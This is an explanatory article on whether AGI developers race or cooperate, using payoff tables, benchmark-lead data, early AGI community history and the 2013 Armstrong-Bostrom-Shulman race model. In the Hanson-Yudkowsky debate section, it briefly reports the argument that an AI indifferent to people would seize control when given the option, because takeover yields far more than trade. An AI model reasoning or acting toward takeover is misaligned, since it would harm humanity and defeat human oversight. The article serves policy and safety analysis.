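# Racing or cooperating to build beneficial AGI

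## What does it mean to call AGI development a race?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies, mostly American or Chinese, are trying to build one, and most say they want it to benefit everyone. They also sell rival products, hire from the same small pool of researchers and sometimes release new models within days of one another. Journalists and executives commonly call this competition a race, and people disagree about whether a race is a good way to get an AGI that benefits everyone.

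Definitions of AGI differ, which affects who would count as having won the race. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale instead of a single threshold. Its "competent" level begins where a system matches the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper rates autonomy separately, so a system that needed constant supervision could reach that level and still fall short of OpenAI's definition.

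By OpenAI's definition of AGI, probably no one has won the race yet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's own capability index. The test covered only one workplace, though, while OpenAI's definition covers most of the economy.

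In the sense that matters for safety, a race is a contest in which arriving first brings a large advantage and each developer (any company or research group trying to build AGI) can move faster by taking less care. It becomes harmful when the developers are also close enough that a little extra speed decides who arrives first. A developer three years ahead of everyone else can spend six months on safety testing and still expect to be first, but a developer six weeks ahead can't take that long if it badly wants to be first.

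### Two payoff tables

To see how this pressure works, suppose two equally skilled developers, A and B, can each either be careful or race, which means skipping safety work to go faster. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one races, it is certain to finish first. A careful winner builds a safe system, while a racer's system ends in disaster with some fixed probability. A safe system is worth 100 to the developer that builds it, and both losing and disaster are worth 0.

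Suppose first that the chance of disaster is 20%. Each cell gives A's expected payoff and then B's.

| Disaster risk 20% | B is careful | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is careful | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| A races | 80, 0 | 40, 40 |

If B is careful, A gets 80 by racing and 50 by being careful. If B races, A gets 40 by racing and nothing by being careful. So A should race whatever B does, and B should reason the same way. Both end up with 40 when they could have had 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Its only Nash equilibrium, the only set of choices from which neither party gains by changing its own choice alone, is for both to race. It is also a collective action problem, because each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

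Now raise the chance of disaster to 60% and leave everything else alone.

| Disaster risk 60% | B is careful | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A is careful | 50, 50 | 0, 40 |
| A races | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |

If B is careful, A now does better by being careful too, since 50 beats 40. If B races, A should still race, since 20 beats 0. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, in which both are careful or both race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after hunters who can each catch a hare alone but can bring down a stag only together. Cooperation needs no outside enforcement, but each developer has to trust the other to be careful.

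In this example the switch comes at a risk of 50%, but this assumes, harshly, that a developer minds losing to a careful rival as much as it minds disaster. If a rival's safe success were worth half as much to it as its own, the switch would come at 25%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in their 2013 race model, use the term "enmity" for how much a developer minds a rival's success. Under OpenAI's charter, the company will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others build safe and beneficial AGI. A developer that fully valued a rival's success in this way would gain nothing by racing at any level of risk.

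Real developers act on their own estimates of the risk, which can differ, and one optimist is enough to prevent cooperation in a stag hunt. If A believes the risk is 20% and B believes it is 60%, A will race. B, anticipating this, will race too, because it expects a payoff of 20 from racing and nothing from holding back.

The same logic can lead to a race to the bottom, in which each developer lowers its safety precautions because the others do. For example, one developer might cut its safety testing from eight weeks to six, its rival might respond by cutting to five, and the first might then cut again.

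Researchers disagree about which table fits AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states face a trust dilemma over superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because the dangers are so great that each state would rather cooperate than race if the other cooperated too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Both arguments are about states, and companies may not rate the danger highly enough for the same reasoning to apply to them.

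Another, less familiar possibility is that racing suits everyone. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which a player gets 2.4 in a round for being unsafe while the other is safe, 2 if both are unsafe, 1 if both are safe and 0.6 for being safe alone. Two unsafe players therefore do better in every round than two safe ones, an arrangement called Deadlock. The game becomes a dilemma because unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything. Without that risk, two players who are always unsafe expect 68 for every 59 that two safe players expect. Being safe together gives a higher expected payoff once the risk exceeds 1 − 59/68, or about 13%. The payoffs were chosen for the experiment, so the 13% can't be applied to real AI. But the game shows that someone who thinks the danger is slight may see no problem for cooperation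 to solve.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield left open whether a race between companies produces a collective action problem, and how severe that problem would be. They expected it to be worse where winning is worth much more than losing, and milder where companies trust one another. They also pointed out that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, since any change to the payoffs that fixes a prisoner's dilemma also fixes a stag hunt. Repeated play can make a prisoner's dilemma behave more like a stag hunt, because each player can punish the other for defecting and reward it for cooperating. This applies quite well to the release of new models, which happens every few weeks, but less well to the arrival of AGI, if whoever gets there first no longer has to worry about what its rivals do next.

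### Three ways to organise the field

One option is to let developers compete independently, each deciding how much care to take, without changing their payoffs. This may work well if the risk is small, or if customers and courts punish carelessness.

Another is for rivals to stay separate but cooperate on safety, for instance by sharing safety research, adopting common standards or letting outsiders inspect their work. This can raise trust and change the payoffs. In the first table above, an agreement that reduced any racer's payoff by more than 30 would make racing against a careful rival worth less than 50, turning the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A reduction of more than 40 would make care the better choice whatever the other side did.

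The remaining option is a shared project, a single AGI effort that several groups or countries own and run together. It has no rival to outrun, although its members may still disagree about how fast to go, and the outcome depends on how well one organisation behaves. Some arrangements mix competition with cooperation. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and to start helping it. This "assist clause" would turn rivalry into something like a shared project near the end of development.

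### How close the leading developers are

The Epoch Capabilities Index provides the best evidence on how close the rivals are. It combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. Epoch AI chose an arbitrary scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

GPT-4 held the top of this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from February 2024 to June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks and a longest stay of 98 days. Some of these models replaced one from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 took the lead from its o1-mini in December 2024. The website Globaia, using the same index, counts 12 changes between laboratories since GPT-4, roughly three a year. Epoch also counts any increase as a new lead, even one well inside the margin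 of error, so some leads would last longer under a stricter rule.

The gaps in points are also small. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in September 2026. On software engineering alone, Fable led Astra by 167 to 164. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead amounts to about seven weeks of progress.

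TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists flagship releases from the three largest American laboratories within ten days of November: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th and Google's Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reported that Epoch rated Astra level with Fable by the end of the month. On a separate index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, Fable 5.2 led only at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, the leading models tied at 62.

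Further down, the order can shift quickly. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the developers as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI), the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.AI, and then Google. Ten weeks later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* described Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as the model that Fable 5.2 had to pass to take first place. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Many are from Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek. Epoch also puts the average gap at 8 points, which would equal nearly seven months of progress at the usual rate, so converting points into time gives only a rough estimate.

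So the leaders are close, at least in the models they let others test. A company may be further ahead with a system it hasn't released, and developers can tune their models to do well on benchmarks.

It is harder to say whether the prize for being first is large. Leading now clearly brings some commercial reward. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* presented the November release as helping Anthropic's stock-market debut, then due the same month. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*, an October article on who will win the AI race in 2027, found that none of the four companies had defined what winning would mean, and noted that a lead on a benchmark is not revenue.

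AGI itself would be a far bigger prize, since on OpenAI's definition it could do most of the work that people now do for pay. But the case for racing depends on the value of having it first. Being first may be worth little if a rival has something just as good seven weeks later, but it is worth a great deal if the first AGI can speed up AI research so much that a short lead becomes a long one. Anthropic's published timeline, as IBTimes Australia reports it, places recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, in early 2027. The value of being first therefore depends on a forecast, and developers who believe the forecast have reason to race whether or not it is right.

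No capability index can show whether developers gain speed by taking less care. That takes evidence about how people and companies behave under competition.

### Does talk of a race create one?

Some researchers object to the word "race". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the risks of an actual race to develop AI from the risks of the story that there is one. The worry is that the story can start a real race, because a developer that keeps hearing that its rivals will stop at nothing has a reason to hurry, even if those rivals would have been willing to wait.

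How much this matters depends on which payoff table applies. In the prisoner's dilemma, talk makes no difference, because racing is the better choice whatever each side expects of the other. In the stag hunt, the better choice depends on those expectations. Let q be the probability A assigns to B being careful. With the numbers in the second table, A's expected payoff is 50q from care and 40q + 20(1 − q) from racing, so care is better only if q is above two-thirds. Talk that lowered q from 70% to 60% would be enough to start a race between two developers who both preferred to avoid one.

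The usual reply is that the incentives to race exist whatever anyone calls them. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh grant much of this, writing that the rhetoric also reflects real changes in strategy, as research groups compete for scarce talent and countries announce ambitions to lead. Recent events also give the reply some support. According to IBTimes Australia, in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly endorsed an essay calling for slower progress, but launches continued through October and November.

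However, this doesn't show that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. A company gives up very little by endorsing an essay, so a rival that doubted the others in August had little reason to trust them in October. In a stag hunt, each developer would also have kept going until new evidence raised its estimate above the threshold.

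## Did the first AGI researchers see one another as rivals or colleagues?

From about 2000 to 2014, few researchers worked openly on AGI, and those who did mostly treated one another as colleagues. They read one another's designs, went to the same conferences and sometimes started projects together. But they disagreed about whether this cooperation could last once someone came close to building AGI.

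Some of the early discussion took place on SL4, a mailing list for people interested in superhuman AI. The people arguing there included Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Ben Goertzel, a mathematician whose company, Webmind, was working on its own AI. The two shared their plans, even though either might have used the other's to build a superhuman AI first. Yudkowsky (2000) reported in an October email, *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, that Goertzel had read his draft on how to build a superhuman AI, and that he himself was waiting to read Webmind's newly released design documents.

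Yudkowsky and Goertzel already disagreed about how quickly a "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for advanced AI that acts for human benefit, would grow more intelligent. According to Yudkowsky, Goertzel imagined this happening slowly, within a human economy. Yudkowsky thought a very rapid rise was more likely. He hoped to persuade Goertzel of this, or at least to get him to agree that designing for a rapid rise made sense.

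### Building a research community

In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser asked Goertzel how he had helped turn AGI into a field of research. Muehlhauser at the time ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had recently changed its name from the Singularity Institute. Goertzel said that building a community had seemed hopeless until about 2002, when he began editing a book by researchers aiming at general intelligence. His working title was "Real AI", but narrower kinds of AI are real too, so he asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

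Goertzel said openly that he mainly wanted to make it easier to attract money and volunteers for his own projects, though he also wanted to encourage other people's. In 2005 he asked Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main interest was human immortality, to help him raise money. Klein struggled to find investors and decided that they should first raise the profile of the whole field. In 2006 they held a free workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, which they paid for themselves. Goertzel discovered there that many AI researchers had AGI projects they kept quiet about to protect their reputations. The first full conference followed in Memphis in 2008, and the organisers have held one every year since.

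This explains much of the friendliness. When most AI researchers thought AGI was slightly disreputable, every serious newcomer made the work easier to fund and to talk about, so Goertzel could serve his own interests by helping people who might one day overtake him. He kept the conferences neutral between technical approaches, although he favoured one himself. It also helped that nobody was close enough to AGI for a lead of a few weeks to matter.

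The researchers could also disagree sharply without breaking off relations. Goertzel was an adviser to MIRI at the time of the interview, in which he told Muehlhauser that MIRI might be framing the problem of Friendly AI too narrowly. He suggested a conference that didn't assume MIRI's approach was the most likely to work.

### Could one team pull far ahead?

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the future of AI with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog Overcoming Bias. They argued partly about how far one group could get without the others. Commenting on nanotechnology in *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (2008) suggested that even highly automated groups might each specialise in part of production and trade with one another. Yudkowsky replied that an ordinary computer does its own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised machines, though he admitted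 that this proved nothing. This matters for racing because a team that depends on others can't easily leave them behind.

On 29 November Hanson addressed rivalry directly in a post called "Total Tech Wars". It began with Yudkowsky's scenario about "ems", emulations of human brains that run on computers. One state develops em researchers a day before anyone else. If advanced nanotechnology already exists, the ems might speed themselves up to 100,000 times human speed within an hour, and to a million times an hour later. The state could publish its methods so that everyone could join in, but it would have to trust that none of its partners was hiding a way to run ems ten times faster still.

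Hanson replied that every new technology helps some people more than others, so people can always describe it as a war. Those who believe the other side wants total victory will conclude that they must get the technology first and never share it. In his view, a total war exists as soon as any substantial group thinks it does.

Robin Hanson accepted that brain emulation could produce one very big winner. If scientists could scan and model brains long before computers were cheap enough, emulated workers, or "ems", would replace human workers gradually as costs fell. If computers were already cheap when the last modelling breakthrough came, the group that made it could suddenly become enormously rich. Even so, he saw no special connection between ems and total war, because most conflicts take place within a system of peace and property, where winners rarely hurt others much by spending their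 gains. He wanted em companies to seek profits and let themselves depend on one another, expecting other companies to do the same.

Hanson also thought that people were biased towards seeing wars of this kind. He wrote that governments have wasted money on many technological races, partly because they overestimate the advantage of moving first. He asked people not to treat someone's discussion of total war as strong evidence that that person would wage one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar point about the word "race" ten years later.

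Yudkowsky preferred the term "winner take all" and said the danger came from the technology, whatever people believed about it. He described three possibilities, which the table below labels smooth, steep and cliffs.

| Path of the technology | If teams keep their discoveries secret | If teams share their discoveries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smooth | No team dominates | No team dominates |
| Steep | One team's advantages compound until it dominates | The leader owns only a small part of the progress and can't dominate |
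| Cliffs | One team makes a discovery that lets it take over | One team can still do this, or can leave the agreement and take over |

Distrust can be self-fulfilling only on the steep path, where it stops the teams from sharing and so allows one of them to dominate. Yudkowsky thought the path to nanotechnology was probably steep, but the path to AI had cliffs.

How much a small lead matters depends on how fast capabilities grow. Suppose that two teams' capabilities double at the same steady rate and that one team is a day ahead. If doubling takes a year, the leader is about 0.2% more capable. If it takes an hour, the teams are 24 doublings apart, and the leader is nearly 17 million times more capable. Someone can reasonably treat a one-day lead as trivial if they expect the slower rate, but not if they expect the faster one.

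Hanson wasn't persuaded. He wrote that if everything is at stake, "winner take all" is total war, and it hardly matters whether the winner shoots the losers or starves them. He argued that any technology can look winner-take-all if people expect others to see it that way. Anyone who thinks AI is far more winner-take-all than every earlier technology therefore needs a very good additional argument, which he had not yet heard from Yudkowsky.

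Yudkowsky answered the next day in "Singletons Rule OK", distinguishing between having power and using it. He defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give some group the option of becoming a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-maker at the top of the world order. A superintelligent AI with nanotechnology that nobody else had would be a singleton, but so would a federated world government with its own military. A group might decline the option. Teams could also make binding agreements in advance and enforce them by inspecting one another's source code or monitoring one another continuously.

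He thought an AI that didn't care about people would take over if it had the option, and compared the choice to getting 10 units of value by trading or 1,000 by taking over. But he believed that a singleton could also be benevolent. He found the alternative abhorrent, because if many powers could attack one another, they would spend vast resources on defence and race to use up whatever was left.

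In the comments, Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose what sort it was, but he worried that creating one might require a war. He doubted that AI was naturally winner-take-all. Asked what he would do if it were, he said that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight. Yudkowsky, who did think AI was naturally winner-take-all, was looking for agreements and thought Hanson should ask how to avoid the war instead.

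So far, no developer has pulled away as Yudkowsky feared. One would expect this if progress is smooth, or if it is steep but discoveries leak out quickly. But Yudkowsky's argument was about a discovery that nobody had yet made, so many years of short leads can't rule it out.

Yudkowsky's attitude to other AGI researchers was also less collegial than his emails with Goertzel suggest. He had tried to reduce conflict between well-meaning projects by proposing "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Projects that accepted this wouldn't have to fight over whether to build a libertarian AI or a social democratic one. But he called some of the other projects' leaders "meddling dabblers" and believed that an AI project run with their level of competence would destroy the world. In the 2013 race model, this is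 enmity close to 1, meaning that a rival's success would be about as bad as a disaster. Someone who believes this has a strong reason to stop the rival from finishing first.

### The case for working in the open

In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) argued that nobody could guarantee a friendly AGI, but that researchers should try to improve the odds. They thought it was probably safer to develop AGI in the open, as programmers develop Linux, than to leave it to a small secret group. More people can find the flaws in open code, and secrecy doesn't give reliable protection because outsiders can seize a secret project and its members can defect. They also distrusted any elite group that claimed to know what was best for everyone. The Singularity Institute had helped found their open-source project, OpenCog, but by 2012 the institute preferred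 closed development.

They wanted researchers to develop AGI and its ethics together and revise their ideas about safety after each advance. They also wanted to start soon, because they thought an early start would make progress slower and leave more time to think. Computers and programming tools keep improving, so turning the same ideas into a working AGI takes longer today than it will in ten years. If careful researchers waited, they argued, people who care little about ethics might later be able to rush ahead by brute force.

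This argument works only if the early start doesn't speed up AGI development by attracting money and talent. Goertzel and Pitt expected exciting results to bring more resources to both AGI development and work on its ethics. Whether that leaves the world safer depends on which grows faster, and they gave no estimate.

The main objection to openness is that it also helps malicious or careless people. Goertzel and Pitt accepted that terrorists could copy an open project, but replied that terrorist groups make little use of the dangerous knowledge already public because their members usually lack the skill to turn it into working technology. They admitted that they couldn't say how far this protection extends. It wouldn't stop a careless company with excellent engineers from copying the code and skipping the safety work.

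*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) reports Bostrom's 2017 argument that open-source AGI would make the race closer by giving everyone the same code. Goertzel argued in the same year that large corporations were the greater worry, since they concentrate wealth and influence government policy in their own favour.

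Goertzel and Pitt had themselves described how a race could start between teams working from their own copies of the same software. One team might try to build an "AGI Nanny", an AI that would police the world and prevent anyone from creating a more advanced AI too early. Another might hurry to build an AI that rapidly improved itself.

Goertzel and Pitt hoped that a community of AGIs with similar ethics could correct any member that went wrong. They conceded that this would fail if one AGI suddenly became much more powerful than the others, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether that would happen.

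### Counting the projects

In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), Seth Baum tried to identify every active AGI project and found 45. According to a summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where he worked, he relied on published information, including eight years of the field's journal and seven years of its conference proceedings. Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the survey in 2020, adding suggestions from readers and searches of Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found 72 active projects, counting any that had published an update in the previous three years.

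Most of this apparent growth came from better searching. The new survey found 25 projects that Baum had missed in 2017, so at least 70 had been active then. Fitzgerald and colleagues also classified the older projects by their new rules, so the groups can be compared.

| | The 45 projects found in 2017 | All 70 now known from 2017 | The 72 active in 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countries involved | 30 | 36 | 37 |
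| Aim to benefit humanity | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Aim to advance knowledge | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Publish source code | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| Work actively on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Acknowledge safety issues only | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Dismiss safety concerns | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| No known position on safety | 26 | 39 | 38 |

Some projects stated several aims. Only three of the projects active in 2020 gave profit as a goal, although 45 belonged to companies. A quarter worked actively on safety, though others may have done so in private. Baum had already noticed that company projects were more likely than academic ones to work on safety and to say they wanted to benefit humanity.

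Many projects were linked. DeepMind and OpenAI worked together on safety research, for example, and Marcus Hutter, who led an academic project called AIXI, was on leave at DeepMind. Of the nine projects with a base or partner in China, six also involved the United States. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that the field was at least partly a community with common goals and might be able to avoid a dangerous race. It helped that most projects were in the United States or allied countries, where governments could more easily agree on rules. But the newly discovered projects had fewer links to the others and were less likely to share their code, which Fitzgerald and colleagues thought could be a sign of more competition.

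The evidence for their hopeful conclusion is rather weak. Any company can easily say that it wants to benefit humanity, and two companies that say so may disagree about what this means or who should be in charge. The counts also give every project equal weight, although some were one person's hobby and the largest had more than 100 full-time staff. If a few large projects were making most of the progress, relations among them mattered far more than links across the whole field.

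Money has also changed the field since then. In its summary of the 2017 survey, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute warned that policy could become much more difficult if AGI research became profitable in the near term. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues saw only hints of this. The leading developers now earn money from each new model, so a survey from before that change can't show that they will still cooperate.

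### What the 2019 Foresight meeting proposed

By 2019 some researchers were studying cooperation between AGI developers as a subject in its own right. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technologies, held a meeting about it in San Francisco that June. The participants included Hanson and people from MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain. Duettmann, Karp and colleagues summarised the discussions in *Artificial General Intelligence*.

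Brian Tse of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI wanted Chinese and foreign developers to cooperate on AI accidents, misuse and racing, and on sharing the benefits of AI. He thought they could do this through industry and academic groups, communities of experts, and partnerships between laboratories. No organisation existed to coordinate this, so he proposed setting one up. The main obstacle was a fear that even well-meant technical exchanges could harm another country's national security.

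In another session, participants discussed how openly researchers should publish. OpenAI had recently withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Duettmann and colleagues describe several options between full publication and secrecy, such as delaying a release while others work on defences, or giving access only to certain groups. This position was more flexible than either side's in the earlier argument over open source. One suggestion was a "red team" of outside experts who would look for ways that new research could cause harm.

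Pindar Wong of the Hong Kong Smart Contracts Initiative proposed that AI chips should produce a verifiable record of the training done on them. A sudden jump in these records would show others that one developer was pulling ahead, so they could try to arrange a pause. The proposal resembles the monitoring Yudkowsky mentioned in 2008, and the warning would have to come before the leader was too far ahead to care.

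Hanson led a session on what might happen if many AIs became powerful together. The participants worried that humans could lose influence even without a single winner, and that competition over several generations could destroy much of what people value. They suggested exploring insurance against robots taking most jobs.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, reported on ideas from an earlier meeting in Puerto Rico. One was a government-funded research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Another was a "windfall clause", a legal promise by an AGI company to share its profits above some very high level. Aguirre thought there were plenty of good ideas but too few capable people to lead the projects.

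A windfall clause would spread the benefits of AGI, but it might not do much to stop a race. If the winner in the first payoff table above had to give half its gains to the public, every number in the table would halve, and racing would still be the better choice for a developer that cares only about its own share.

Giving the money to the losing developer would work better. Two careful developers would still expect 50 each, since their payments to each other would balance out on average. But a developer that raced against a careful rival would keep only part of its 80. If it had to hand over more than 37.5%, it would keep less than 50, so it would do better to be careful too. If it had to hand over more than half, being careful would be better whatever the rival did.

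## Why would a race make the winning system less safe?

In the payoff tables so far, each developer can only be careful or race, and the danger of a racer's system is fixed in advance. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let each team choose how much care to take, then worked out how much care would remain once every team had responded to the others. Several later models build on theirs.

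The model has n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number from 0 to µ with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so each unit of safety slows the team by one unit. The team with the highest score builds the first AGI, and only that team's safety affects the outcome. Its AGI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

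A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0 (a team doesn't mind who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The number µ measures how much talent and resources matter compared with skipping precautions. At µ = 1, the least capable team taking no precautions would tie with the most capable team taking every precaution, because both would score 0. At µ = 10, skipping every precaution makes up for only a tenth of the difference between the most and least capable teams.

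### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013. Groups knew what money and skills they had, but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work.

Since the teams all know the same things, we can look for a single level of safety s that no team would want to change alone. Suppose every team is at s and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

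- Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it on average, and losing is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of losing is worth the difference, se. The cut therefore gains it εse/µ.
- It already had a 1/n chance of winning. If it would have won anyway, its system is now more dangerous by ε, so the cut costs it ε/n.

At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, this value is 1 or more, so every team takes complete precautions.

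For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, the formula gives s = 0.5. If both were at 0.8, a team that lowered its safety by 0.01 would gain 0.008 in expected payoff from being likelier to win and lose 0.005 from the added risk of disaster, so both would lower their safety. If both were at 0.3, the same change would gain only 0.003 and still lose 0.005, so both would do better by adding precautions. They settle at 0.5, with a 50% chance of disaster.

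Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could become less safe gradually, each reducing its safety a little in response to the others. In this case, the race to the bottom stops before the teams give up all safety. Winning is worth less when the winning system is likely to fail, so at some point more speed is no longer worth the extra danger.

### What happens when teams know more

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but nobody else's. The same trade-off gives a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so weaker teams take less care. A weak team rarely wins, so extra danger in its system rarely harms it, and its best hope of winning is to go faster.

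Strong teams don't make up for this by being more careful. No team takes more care than it would have taken in ignorance, because the denominator en − e + 1 is never smaller than en and x is never larger than µ. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, the strongest possible team chooses 0.5 and any weaker team chooses less.

If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team wins, and its safety s depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to set its own safety more than Δ below the leader's, so its system would succeed with a probability of at most s − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. Staying behind is at least as good as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so this is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity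 of 1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, it can choose 0.6. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can take every precaution.

Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the overall risk.

| What each team knows | Safety | Risk of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ is below en, otherwise 0 |
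| Its own capability, x | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − (µ × n)/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ is below en − e + 1, otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e for the winner | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e, otherwise the same plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

The safety levels in the middle column can't exceed 1. At µ = 1, the formulas give these risks:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
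| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning a case where learning something true does harm.

Whether it's riskier for teams to know about one another (public information) or only about themselves (private information) depends on e and µ. When e = 1, the two risks are equal if µ is at most 1, which is why they match in the table, but public information is riskier if µ is higher. In that case, the risk for two teams at µ = 2 is 33% with private information and 42% with public information. At µ = 10, the risks are 1.3% and 9.7%, respectively.

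With private information, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. With public information, even a very strong leader takes big risks if the runner-up is close behind.

But public information can also reassure a leader. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the lead is at least 0.5 a quarter of the time, and the leader then takes complete precautions. This helps make public information safer than private information in this case.

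AGI developers are probably closest to the public case, since Epoch's index shows each developer that its rivals are only a few weeks behind. But nobody knows how to convert points on an index into values of c, and companies can hide their unreleased systems. The model also leaves out the possibility that a team learns how dangerous its system is as it gets closer to AGI. A company that took little care with weak models might take much more if its own tests suggested that a stronger one was dangerous.

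### Enmity and the number of teams

Lower enmity reduces the risk because a team gains less by winning. If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5 when nobody has information and µ = 1, the risk falls from 80% to 60% for five teams and from 50% to zero for two.

Enmity can be high even between teams that have nothing against each other. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) distinguishes enmity between existing rivals from enmity that comes from the size of the prize. Two hostile states won't take great risks to develop a slightly better tank, because they lose little by coming second. AGI developers would also avoid great risks if they lost little by coming second.

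Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging. Another approach is the windfall clause, the promise to share very high profits that came up at the Foresight meeting. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added one to the 2013 model. If the winner must give away a share t of its prize, enmity in effect falls from e to e(1 − t)/(1 − td), where d measures how little the teams value the donation, from 0 if they like it as much as keeping the money to 1 if it means nothing to them.

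Suppose two teams with e = 1 promise to give away half the prize, and d = 0.4. Their enmity falls to 0.625. With no information and µ = 1, the risk falls from 50% to 20%. If d = 1, enmity doesn't change, as in the earlier example of a winner that gives half its gains to the public. Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed it, so nobody would lose by signing first.

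More teams usually raise the risk. With no information, cutting safety by ε adds ε/µ to a team's chance of winning, however many rivals it has. The extra danger matters only if the team would have won anyway, and with n teams the chance of that is 1/n, which falls as teams join. With public information, more teams mean a closer runner-up. At µ = 1, the average lead is one third with two teams and one sixth with five.

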